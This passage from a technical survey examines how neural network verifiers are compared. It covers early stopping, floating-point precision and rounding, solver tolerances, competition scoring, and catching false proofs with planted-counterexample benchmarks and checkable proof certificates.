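Kaulen and colleagues' method pauses the verifier every 10 seconds and records measurements. Some describe the instance and stay fixed, such as the first bounds on the output, the result of an adversarial attack and the number of unstable neurons. Others describe the progress of the search, such as the current bounds, the number of parts the problem has been split into, the share of parts already settled and the depth of splitting. A random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, then estimates the probability of a timeout. If this exceeds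 a threshold θ, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". Each checkpoint has its own random forest, trained on other instances of the same benchmark. The measurements of search progress were the most useful. The number of unstable neurons contributed little, which Kaulen and colleagues attribute to the 600-second limit being too short to explore the whole search tree.

They tested the method on 11 benchmarks with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, although not every tool could run every benchmark. With θ = 0.99, it reduced running time by 64% on average. Adding up their results for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks shows what different thresholds save and lose:

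| Threshold θ | GPU-hours | Instances solved | Instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 5,785 | – |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 48.9 | 5,744 | 41 |
| 0.50 | 35.1 | 5,625 | 160 |

The cautious threshold reduces the time by 78% and loses 0.3% of the solved instances. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 saves another 36 hours but loses more than nine times as many instances.

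Shortening the time limit would work less well than early stopping. On the Marabou benchmark, early stopping used 2.5 GPU-hours and lost one of the 193 instances that α,β-CROWN solved. A 10-second limit would use at most 1.4 GPU-hours but would lose 11 to 15 of those instances.

The results vary between tools and benchmarks. On the Marabou benchmark, VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 solved instances, probably because the classifier had little training data, since few runs finished after the first checkpoint. Oval saved no time on a small convolutional network, where few of its runs timed out. The average saving may also be higher than a typical user would get, because when a competition benchmark offered several networks, Kaulen and colleagues chose the ones with the most timeouts.

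The savings also leave out the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on completed runs, and each classifier learned from four fifths of a benchmark's instances and was tested on the rest. Someone with only 500 instances would first have to run many of them with the full time limit, and would save much less than 64%. The method better suits a user who has to verify 10,000 images on one network and can learn from the first few hundred.

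Early stopping also complicates a comparison of running times. If a method stops a run after 30 seconds, the researcher knows only that the full run would have taken longer than that. Standard survival analysis assumes that the decision to stop a run is unrelated to how much longer it would have taken, but here the method stops runs because it predicts they will take much longer. A fit that ignored this would make the verifier look too fast. For a PAR score, counting such a run as a full 600-second timeout is safer.

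Under the competition's current rules, a verifier gains nothing by stopping early, because it can't use the remaining time on another instance. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions. If this gave each tool one time budget for a whole benchmark, a verifier could give up on instances it was unlikely to solve in time and spend longer on others. The competition would then also measure how well verifiers predict timeouts.

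## Can verifiers with different numerical precision be compared fairly?

Two verifiers with the same machine and time limit can still do different amounts of work for the same answer, because one may calculate with 32-bit numbers and the other with 64-bit numbers. Tool descriptions may call this a difference in "precision", but the word has other uses. One sentence in the description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, mentions both "precise abstractions", meaning tight bounds, and floating-point soundness, which concerns rounding.

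Numerical precision is the number format and rounding that a tool uses in its arithmetic. Tolerance is the amount by which a solution may violate a constraint and still count as satisfying it. Bound tightness is how close the computed limits come to the true range of the output. All three affect running time. Low numerical precision and loose tolerances can also produce wrong answers, whereas a loose bound only leaves the verifier without an answer.

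### Rounding errors

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums give 1, but the same thing happens with 10¹⁶ in place of 10⁸.

An error like this can make a verifier discard a part of the search that it should have kept. Suppose the lower bound on some part is (10⁸ − 1) − 10⁸ + 0.5, which equals −0.5. A verifier that adds from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets 0.5 and concludes that the part contains no counterexample, although the true bound doesn't rule one out.

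Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, but small errors add up. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about

n × u × S,

where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is the largest relative error in one rounding step. The value of u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. With n = 1,000 and S = 100, the error can reach 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic but only about 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because many of them cancel. But if this sum were a lower bound and came out at 0.001, only the 64-bit result would guarantee that the true value is positive.

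The 64-bit format uses more time and memory. Each number takes twice the space, so a GPU can hold only about half as many parts of the search at once. Many GPUs also do 64-bit arithmetic far more slowly than 32-bit arithmetic, including the A10G, the GPU in the machine that ten of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition chose. If each further unstable neuron doubles the work, a tool that runs 32 times slower can handle only five fewer unstable neurons in the same time. But on a cactus plot with a logarithmic time axis, the same slowdown moves the curve one and a half powers of ten to the right, making the algorithm look much worse.

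### Outward rounding and what it costs

A verifier can keep its bounds valid by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which is called outward rounding. In the example above, 10⁸ − 1 lies between the 32-bit numbers 10⁸ − 8 and 10⁸. Subtracting 10⁸ gives the interval [−8, 0], and adding 0.5 gives [−7.5, 0.5]. The interval contains the true value, −0.5, and its lower limit is negative, so the verifier does not discard the part.

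Outward rounding makes bounds looser. For example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is exactly 1, but outward rounding gives [0, 8], so the verifier can't show that the result is positive. It has to split the part again or give up. Outward rounding also takes extra time, because the lower and upper limits need different rounding directions, which fast matrix routines on GPUs don't normally offer. A verifier can instead use ordinary rounding and then widen each result by an error limit such as n × u × S.

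The extra width can grow from layer to layer like any other interval. If the first layer adds an allowance of 0.00001 and each of the next six layers multiplies widths by 8, the allowance reaches 2.6 at the output. In 64-bit arithmetic it would start about 500 million times smaller and stay negligible. Ensuring soundness therefore mostly makes a 64-bit verifier slower, but it may prevent a 32-bit verifier from proving some properties it could otherwise prove.

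In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured this loss. The method proves that a classifier's answer stays the same when the input moves by at most ε. Its basic check requires the winning score to lead every other score by more than L × ε, where L limits how fast the lead can change as the input moves. Murray increases the required lead by an allowance for the difference between the network's floating-point and exact outputs at all inputs within ε. For example, an input with a lead of 0.50, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3 passes the basic check because 0.50 is more than 0.45. It still passes with a rounding allowance of 0.001 but fails with one of 0.1.

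On most of Murray's networks, the allowance for rounding removed few proofs. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network, where running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its rounding errors recovered most of the lost proofs. GPUPoly, a GPU-based analysis in the verifier ERAN that also accounts for rounding, did far worse in 32-bit arithmetic and proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Even after Murray changed it to allow less for rounding than soundness requires, it lost most of the proofs it would have found with exact arithmetic on three networks. Murray's tool was also more than ten times faster than ERAN. Some of the networks came from earlier work on the same kind of check, so they probably suit Murray's method better than they suit GPUPoly. But GPUPoly's losses are measured against its own exact-arithmetic results, so they don't depend on the comparison between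 the two tools, and they show how many proofs a verifier can lose by using sound 32-bit arithmetic.

A verifier that uses exact fractions avoids rounding but is slow. Murray found that computing the limit L, one step of the method, was orders of magnitude faster in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked errors than in exact fractions.

Another option is to analyse the network as a computer program and model every rounding step as the machine performs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. Without added models of mathematical functions, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CPAchecker and UAutomizer, the two leading C verifiers in SV-COMP 2026, gave 37 and 36 correct answers. These tools lack the specialised bounds of neural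 network verifiers, so exact rounding is probably not the only reason they gave so few correct answers.

### Which network the proof is about

Murray points out that rounding matters both in the verifier's own calculations and in the running network. A verifier with outward rounding can prove a property of the network as a mathematical function over exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that most methods that handle rounding carefully do so for this purpose. But a deployed network also rounds, and published work, including their paper and Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), shows that rounding can invalidate a proof for that network.

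The answer "holds" can therefore come with different guarantees. A tool with ordinary rounding gives strong evidence that the property holds for the mathematical network, and a tool with outward rounding can prove it. A tool like Murray's is meant to prove the property for the network as it runs under stated rules of arithmetic, which in Murray's case assume that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest representable number. A cactus plot counts all these answers equally, although the stronger guarantees usually take more work.

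### Tolerance in mixed-integer solvers

A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi also calculates in floating point, so it cannot insist that every constraint hold exactly. The encoding described earlier gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that should be 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. One of its constraints has the form

x ≤ Mδ,

where x is the neuron's output and M is a constant at least as large as any value x can take. If δ = 0, the output must be zero. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the solver also accepts δ = 0.00001 as "off". If M = 10⁴, the constraint becomes x ≤ 0.1, so a neuron that should be off can output 0.1. If the next layer multiplies this by 50, the error becomes 5.

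A smaller M reduces the problem. If the verifier has computed an upper bound of 4 on the neuron's output, it can set M = 4, and the same tolerance allows an output of only 0.00004. Loose bounds therefore worsen solver errors as well as slowing the search. In the earlier network, where interval widths double at every layer, an input range of width 1 grows to more than 10⁴ after 14 layers.

Bunel and colleagues ran into this problem on CollisionDetection, a data set from earlier work by Ehlers. Some of its properties lie extremely close to the boundary between "holds" and "violated", because they came from a binary search for the size of the region around a training example in which the network's prediction stays the same. Bunel and colleagues tried four mixed-integer variants. Three only checked whether any solution had an output of zero or less, and each returned some false counterexamples.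 The fourth minimised the output, stopped only when it found a negative value, and solved all 500 problems. Bunel and colleagues attribute the false counterexamples to the large constants in the encoding, and they give the same explanation for the errors of the baseline that passed the constraints directly to Gurobi. That baseline returned false counterexamples only for properties that really are violated, so its verdicts were still correct.

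Minimising the network's output helps because it leaves room for numerical error. Suppose the solver lets an "off" neuron output 0.1, which lowers the network's output by 0.1. If the solver stops at an output of 0, the real output is 0.1 and the input is not a counterexample. If it continues until the output is −3, the real output is −2.9 and the counterexample is valid.

Looser tolerances often let a solver stop sooner, but they also make it accept more solutions, so the typical error is a false counterexample. A verifier can catch this error by running the network on the returned input. A wrong proof is harder to notice because there is no input to check. It can occur when rounding or an unsafe shortcut makes the solver discard a branch that contains a counterexample. Szász and colleagues warn that sophisticated solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

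Branch and bound can have its own tolerance. In the general form that Bunel and colleagues describe, the search stops when the lower and upper bounds on the minimum output differ by less than a small amount. If that amount is 0.001 and the bounds are −0.0004 and 0.0003, the search stops without establishing whether the minimum is positive, so reporting "holds" would be a guess. The version for verification avoids this by discarding a part only when its lower bound is above zero.

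### Bound tightness as a setting

Bound tightness affects a verifier's speed but not what its proof establishes. In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation proved the property without splitting, while interval arithmetic needed one split to prove the same property.

The choice of bounds can greatly affect speed even when nothing else changes. On the ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues found that the same mixed-integer encoding ran much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from the triangle relaxation. The search also slowed when they replaced each neuron's separate lower and upper bounds with a single constant, the larger of the two in absolute value.

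Many verifiers let the user choose how much work to put into bounds, and the choice can reverse a comparison. For example, a tool's fast setting might take 0.01 seconds for each part of a problem, and its tight setting 1 second. An easy instance needs 20 parts with the fast setting and 5 with the tight one, so it takes 0.2 seconds or 5 seconds. A hard instance needs 100,000 parts with the fast setting and 500 with the tight one, so it takes 1,000 seconds or 500 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, only the tight setting solves both. A researcher who runs a new tool with its best setting and an older tool with its fast one could report an improvement that comes from the settings alone.

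In the competition, each team supplies the parameters for its own tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers choose the starting method for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. Letting teams choose their own parameters is a fair way to compare what each team can achieve, but it doesn't show which tool would do best for a user who keeps the default settings. The organizers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

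### What developers report about their arithmetic

Only two of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mention number formats or rounding. The developers of α,β-CROWN say that it runs on CPUs and GPUs with 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, but not which format it used on which benchmark. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs.

The limit to CPUs is new. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* contains the same claim without that limit, and that year PyRAT ran on a machine with no GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, which its developers say it can use for large networks. A "holds" result from PyRAT in 2026 may therefore be protected against rounding errors or not, depending on which processor did the calculation, and the results don't distinguish the two cases. PyRAT is also closed-source, so outsiders can't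 check the claim by reading its code.

When α,β-CROWN solves an instance in less time than PyRAT, faster arithmetic could be part of the reason, along with better bounds, better search and different use of the GPU. Running α,β-CROWN in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the same instances would show how much time it saves by using 32-bit numbers. It would not show how much time outward rounding would add, because neither run would use it, and even the 64-bit results would not be guaranteed against rounding error.

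### Two rankings in 2025

The competition checks a counterexample by running the network on the input the tool returns. Some tools also report the output they calculated, but the organizers ignore it and use the output from ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample.

In 2025, the organizers found that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations across different machines, explains that the same network can give different outputs because software may add numbers in a different order, merge several operations into one or schedule them differently. Programs that always give identical results exist, but they take considerable engineering work and run more slowly.

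The organizers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Wu (2025) noted in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the choice changed the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place. The table shows the scores and the number of answers counted as wrong in the main part of the competition.

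| Verifier | Score, no tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance did not change any tool's number of accepted counterexamples. The scores changed because 433 "holds" answers were counted as wrong when the organizers accepted another tool's counterexample as a refutation. SobolBox, whose "holds" answers are not proofs, gave 382 of these 433. The other 51, from NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV, are about 0.8% of the "holds" answers from the six tools other than SobolBox.

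Such a small share could change the ranking because a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Each of NNV's 19 affected answers therefore lowered its score by 160 points before scaling. The total was 3,040 points, as much as 304 correct answers earned. The organizers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which is why nnenum gained half a point although none of its own results changed.

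The two rankings don't show which verifiers were correct on the disputed instances. A counterexample that passes only with a tolerance might be a real one that fails without it because of rounding on the evaluation machine, or it might only come close to violating a property that holds.

### Exact inputs and tolerant outputs in 2026

Suppose a counterexample needs an output of zero or less, and the smallest output on some instance is 0.00005. The property therefore holds. Tool P proves this, but Tool Q returns the input with the smallest output and reports a violation.

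If the organizers accept outputs up to 10⁻⁴, Q's input passes, because 0.00005 is less than 0.0001. Two contradictory answers can then both count as correct, because Q has in effect shown that the output can fall to 0.0001 or below, and P has shown that it cannot fall to zero. If Q's input also counts as a refutation, P loses 150 points for a correct proof. Q's input would fail under the 10⁻⁶ tolerance from 2025, but the same conflict would arise on an instance with a minimum of 0.0000005.

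Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 rules handle this conflict. The input must satisfy the original specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on a CPU with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and related software, and classify the result as follows.

| Input within the region? | Reference output | Points for the tool | Can it refute a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Violates the property exactly | Full | Yes |
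| Yes | Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full | No |
| Yes | Misses by more than 10⁻⁴ | Penalty | No |
| No | Any | Penalty | No |

Under this rule, P and Q both earn 10 points in the example. P is no longer penalized for being right about the original property, though Q still earns points for being wrong about it. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because, without the output tolerance, a tool could lose points for a real counterexample that the reference program rounded slightly differently.

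The input needs a stricter rule because a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. Suppose an input x may be at most 1, and near that limit the output is 0.0005 − 1,000(x − 1). At x = 1 the output is positive. At x = 1.000001 it is −0.0005, which looks like a clear violation even though the input is only one millionth outside the allowed region. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a tool that rounds an upper limit of 0.1 to the nearest 32-bit number can return an input just outside the region. To follow the exact rule, the tool should round such limits inward.

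An absolute output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is stricter on benchmarks with larger outputs. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so two rounding steps exceed the tolerance. Near 0.01, the tolerance covers about 100,000 steps. Rescaling a network's last layer could therefore move a counterexample from one row of the table to another, so scale matters here as it does for the PCAMNIST margins.

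Fixing the software makes the check repeatable, but the reference output is still rounded. ONNX Runtime might compute +0.00001 for a real violation of −0.00002. The tool that found the violation would earn full points, but so would a tool that wrongly reported "holds". The check also runs on the CPU of whichever machine the team chose, so two teams could in principle get different results for the same borderline input.

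The check also covers only counterexamples. A verifier that gains speed from 32-bit arithmetic loses nothing for a wrong "holds" unless another tool finds an input that violates the property exactly. (Tests for faulty tools, which a later section describes, can expose some of these errors.)

### What a fair comparison should fix or report

A comparison of two algorithms should use the same number format, rounding method and solver tolerances for both. If the tools don't allow this, the researcher can run each one in every format it supports and plot the curves separately. A comparison of complete tools can leave these choices to the developers, but it should report:

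- **Arithmetic:** the number format and processor for every run, and whether the tool rounded outward or otherwise accounted for errors.
- **Guarantee:** whether "holds" refers to the mathematical network or to the network as it runs, and under what assumptions. Answers with different guarantees need separate curves.
- **Solver settings:** the tolerances, the largest constant M in any mixed-integer encoding, and how far above zero a bound had to be before the tool reported a proof.
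- **Bound settings:** the method and effort for each benchmark, who chose them, and whether that person had seen the test instances.
- **Counterexamples:** the exact input, the reference output, and the software and processor that produced it. With the output value, a reader can apply a different tolerance without running everything again.

Benchmark designers can also reduce the number of disputed instances. If they know the minimum output, they can avoid instances where it is within the tolerance of zero, or group them separately. If they don't know it, they can recount the results without the instances where the best counterexample came within 10⁻⁴ of the boundary. If a verifier's lead disappears in the recount, that lead depends on how the tools and the organizers handled rounding.

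## How are wrong answers found and counted?

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network once on the counterexample. No single run can confirm that a property holds, and checking that result with a second verifier may take as long as the first verification. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this difference. Every violation has a short certificate, but if every true property also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open question.

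A faulty verifier can therefore have an excellent cactus plot. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported that every property in the vision transformer benchmark held, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

The 2026 competition had the same weakness. According to Ladner and colleagues' results, nobody found a counterexample in four of the 24 benchmarks in its main part: NN4Sys (networks for databases and video streaming), VGGNet16 (a large image classifier), YOLO (an object detector) and the vision transformers. A program that immediately answered "holds" for all 484 instances in these four benchmarks would have matched or beaten every real verifier on each of them. On the vision transformers, ACT reported that all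 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition had no way to check.

### Planting counterexamples

One solution is to test verifiers on instances with known answers. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench by training networks to contain counterexamples that standard searches miss. A verifier that reports "holds" for one of these instances is wrong, even if no other tool finds a counterexample.

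The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels, and each region extends 0.2 or 0.5 from its centre in every direction. In half of the instances, Zhou and colleagues choose a point near a corner of the region to become the counterexample. They then train the network on an objective with two conflicting parts. The first makes the network misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easier to find. The second is adversarial training, in which an attack repeatedly searches the region for misclassified inputs and the training corrects them. Each correction tends to undo earlier ones, so every round also uses the attack's results from up to 300 recent rounds.

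The trained network is wrong at the chosen point, but an attack finds no errors elsewhere in the region. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from the planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was only 0.00026 and 0.00073. They then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and removed every counterexample the attacks found. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, in 26 networks with nine architectures. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances, so developers can't assume that every property is violated.

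Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 20 | 10 |
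| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh activation | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could run the vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof on the networks with only fully connected layers, convolutional layers and ReLUs, so the faults seem to come from how verifiers handle less common features.

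The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the package they use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each window of values with its mean, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. auto_LiRPA treated the stride as always equal to the window's width. With four values, a window of two and a stride of one, the layer produces three means, but a stride of two would give only two. The package's developers fixed the fault with the help of the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

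This fault also shows a limit of comparing tools with each other. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on wrong answers because they shared code, so their agreement was weak evidence. SuperSimple, the basic entrant of 2026, uses the same package.

### Turning logic formulas into networks

A designer can also obtain known answers without training anything. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) collected 607 properties of neural network code written in C. For some properties, they derived the answer from the mathematical structure of the function. For small networks with one input, they tried every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about 2.15 billion values. Two inputs would give about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to try. For the rest, they relied on results from the 2022 competition and kept a violated property only if they could reproduce its counterexample. All six program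 verifiers they tested gave many wrong answers, probably partly because the tools did not fully support C's mathematical functions.

Manino later proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark for the neural network competition. It has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, each with v variables (between 2 and 100) and c clauses (between v and 5v). Each formula becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

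The following formulas fit this description:

y₁ = 1 − the sum over all clauses of max(0, 1 − p − q − r),

y₂ = the sum over all variables of [max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)].

The first formula uses the expression for a clause "p or q or r" from Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness argument, with a negated variable x written as 1 − x. The second output is zero if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The encoding needs this output because setting every input to ½ makes the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, which gives y₁ = 1 for any formula. Since y₂ = v/2 there, that input doesn't count as a counterexample.

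Small rounding errors can't change the answer when one of these formulas is unsatisfiable. If y₂ equals some D below 1, the inputs differ from a true/false assignment by D in total. At least one clause is false under that assignment, so its terms add up to at most D, and y₁ is at most D. Every input therefore misses one of the two conditions by at least ½. But when the formula is satisfiable, the tool must return an almost exact solution. An input of 0.999 instead of 1 gives y₂ = 0.001, which is outside the competition's tolerance.

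### Results on the two sets in 2026

The competition used 60 instances of SoundnessBench on two new networks, which have about 12,000 inputs, up from at most 75. The table shows accepted proofs, accepted counterexamples and penalized answers for both sets. A dash means the results list no answers from the tool.

| Verifier | SoundnessBench: proofs | Counterexamples | Penalized | SAT ReLU: proofs | Counterexamples | Penalized |
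|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | – | – | – | 0 | 50 | 0 |
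| SobolBox | – | – | – | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 42 |

(Vibecheck comes from Stony Brook University and Bright from the University of Kent. Agate is an early version of a framework by David Shriver.)

The tools had missed most of the counterexamples in the original SoundnessBench networks. Those in the new networks were easier to find, and α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 of them. It still lost first place on the benchmark because of its one penalized answer.

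Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers as an idea for future competitions. Under the 2026 rules, a false proof could be caught only if another tool found a counterexample, so the harder SoundnessBench's counterexamples are to find, the fewer false proofs the competition is likely to catch.

SobolBox has no recorded wrong answers on SAT ReLU, but it never reported "holds" on this set, and its "holds" answers are not proofs. Its developer describes a separate search mode for problems with binary inputs and outputs that never reports "holds", and SobolBox probably used that mode here. A good result on a public test therefore doesn't show that a tool is sound elsewhere.

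### The wrong answers of 2026

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 answers in the main part of the competition as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, 16 other benchmarks 294 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
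| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 | |

These counts combine two different errors. A false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. A missing or malformed counterexample may come from a tool that found a real violation but did not write it to the file correctly.

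Most of Agate's errors seem to be the less serious kind. Shriver attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, in the code that prepares them for output. The results fit this explanation, since the organizers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples and its number of penalties is often close to the number of violated properties (661 and 662 on safeNLP, 46 and 47 on ACAS Xu).

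However, the bug can't explain every case. On a benchmark about electricity grids, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, and nobody refuted these proofs. Agate received 15 penalties there, and only seven properties were left unproved, so at least eight penalties were for properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. A "holds" answer on those would have counted as correct, so Agate must have reported violations. The same reasoning gives at least five such cases on cGAN, a set of image-generating networks, and one on NN4Sys. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, at least 14 of Agate's 955 errors are false alarms. One reason may be that Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities.

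The totals are less informative for the other tools. ACT proved all 64 of the distribution-shift properties that hold, so its seven penalties there must be for violated properties. They could be false proofs or invalid counterexamples. The organizers publish each tool's result files, so someone could count how many of each there were.

Some false proofs may be missing from the counts. On cGAN, SobolBox received credit for nine "holds" answers, one more than any other tool, although these answers are not proofs. The ninth counted as correct because nobody found a counterexample to it.

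Developers can also look for errors without a counterexample. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the computed values stay within the verifier's bounds. If any value falls outside them by more than rounding allows, the bounds are wrong. The check can miss an error if the bounds are wrong only for inputs it doesn't sample, or if they are so loose that the values stay within them despite the error.

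### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also support a "holds" answer with a proof, which a separate program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs optimized for speed, so proving them correct is usually impractical. With a proof, users need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler.

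Isac and colleagues' proofs are trees that record how the search split neurons into "on" and "off" cases. Each leaf contains multipliers showing that the linear constraints there contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives an impossible inequality, such as 5 ≤ 4.

The two-input network from the beginning has a very short proof of this kind. A counterexample to y > −5 would need a + b ≥ 5. In the branch where s ≥ 0, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = 0, while x₁ and x₂ are each at most 2. With every multiplier equal to 1, the constraints add up to

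5 ≤ a + b = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.

The branch where s ≤ 0 gives the same contradiction with the signs of x₁ and x₂ reversed. The proof consists of one split and two lists of ones.

The checker confirms that every split has both branches and then does the arithmetic at each leaf. It also checks lemmas, which are bounds the verifier derived along the way, such as "b is at most 4, so a is at least 1". It never has to choose a split or solve a linear program. The arithmetic needs no division, which makes it more numerically stable. Small rounding errors in the multipliers are also harmless, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid inequality, and the checker only has to confirm that no values within the variables' ranges satisfy it. If the verifier reached "holds" through a numerical error, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

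The checker may also contain errors. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and includes a formal proof of the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker uses. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that lets users give up some reliability for speed, for example by accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

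A valid proof can still be about the wrong network. A checker that took its constraints from software with the pooling error described above could accept a false result. To avoid this, the checker has to derive the constraints from the network file independently.

### What proofs cost

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a verifier that produces proofs needs much more memory and has to switch off optimizations that the proof format doesn't support, which slows the search. The paper proposes proving the property on a smaller, simplified network to get shorter proofs, but describes this as work in progress.

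Proofs can be large enough for memory to matter. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for one of the ACAS Xu properties, and a tree with that many splits has about as many leaves. If each leaf stored 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the proof would take up about 0.3 gigabytes, not counting lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) attributes the large size of existing proofs to the many lemmas that verifiers record during the search. Its best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. These figures compare shortened proofs with the original ones, so they don't measure how much producing proofs slows a verifier down.

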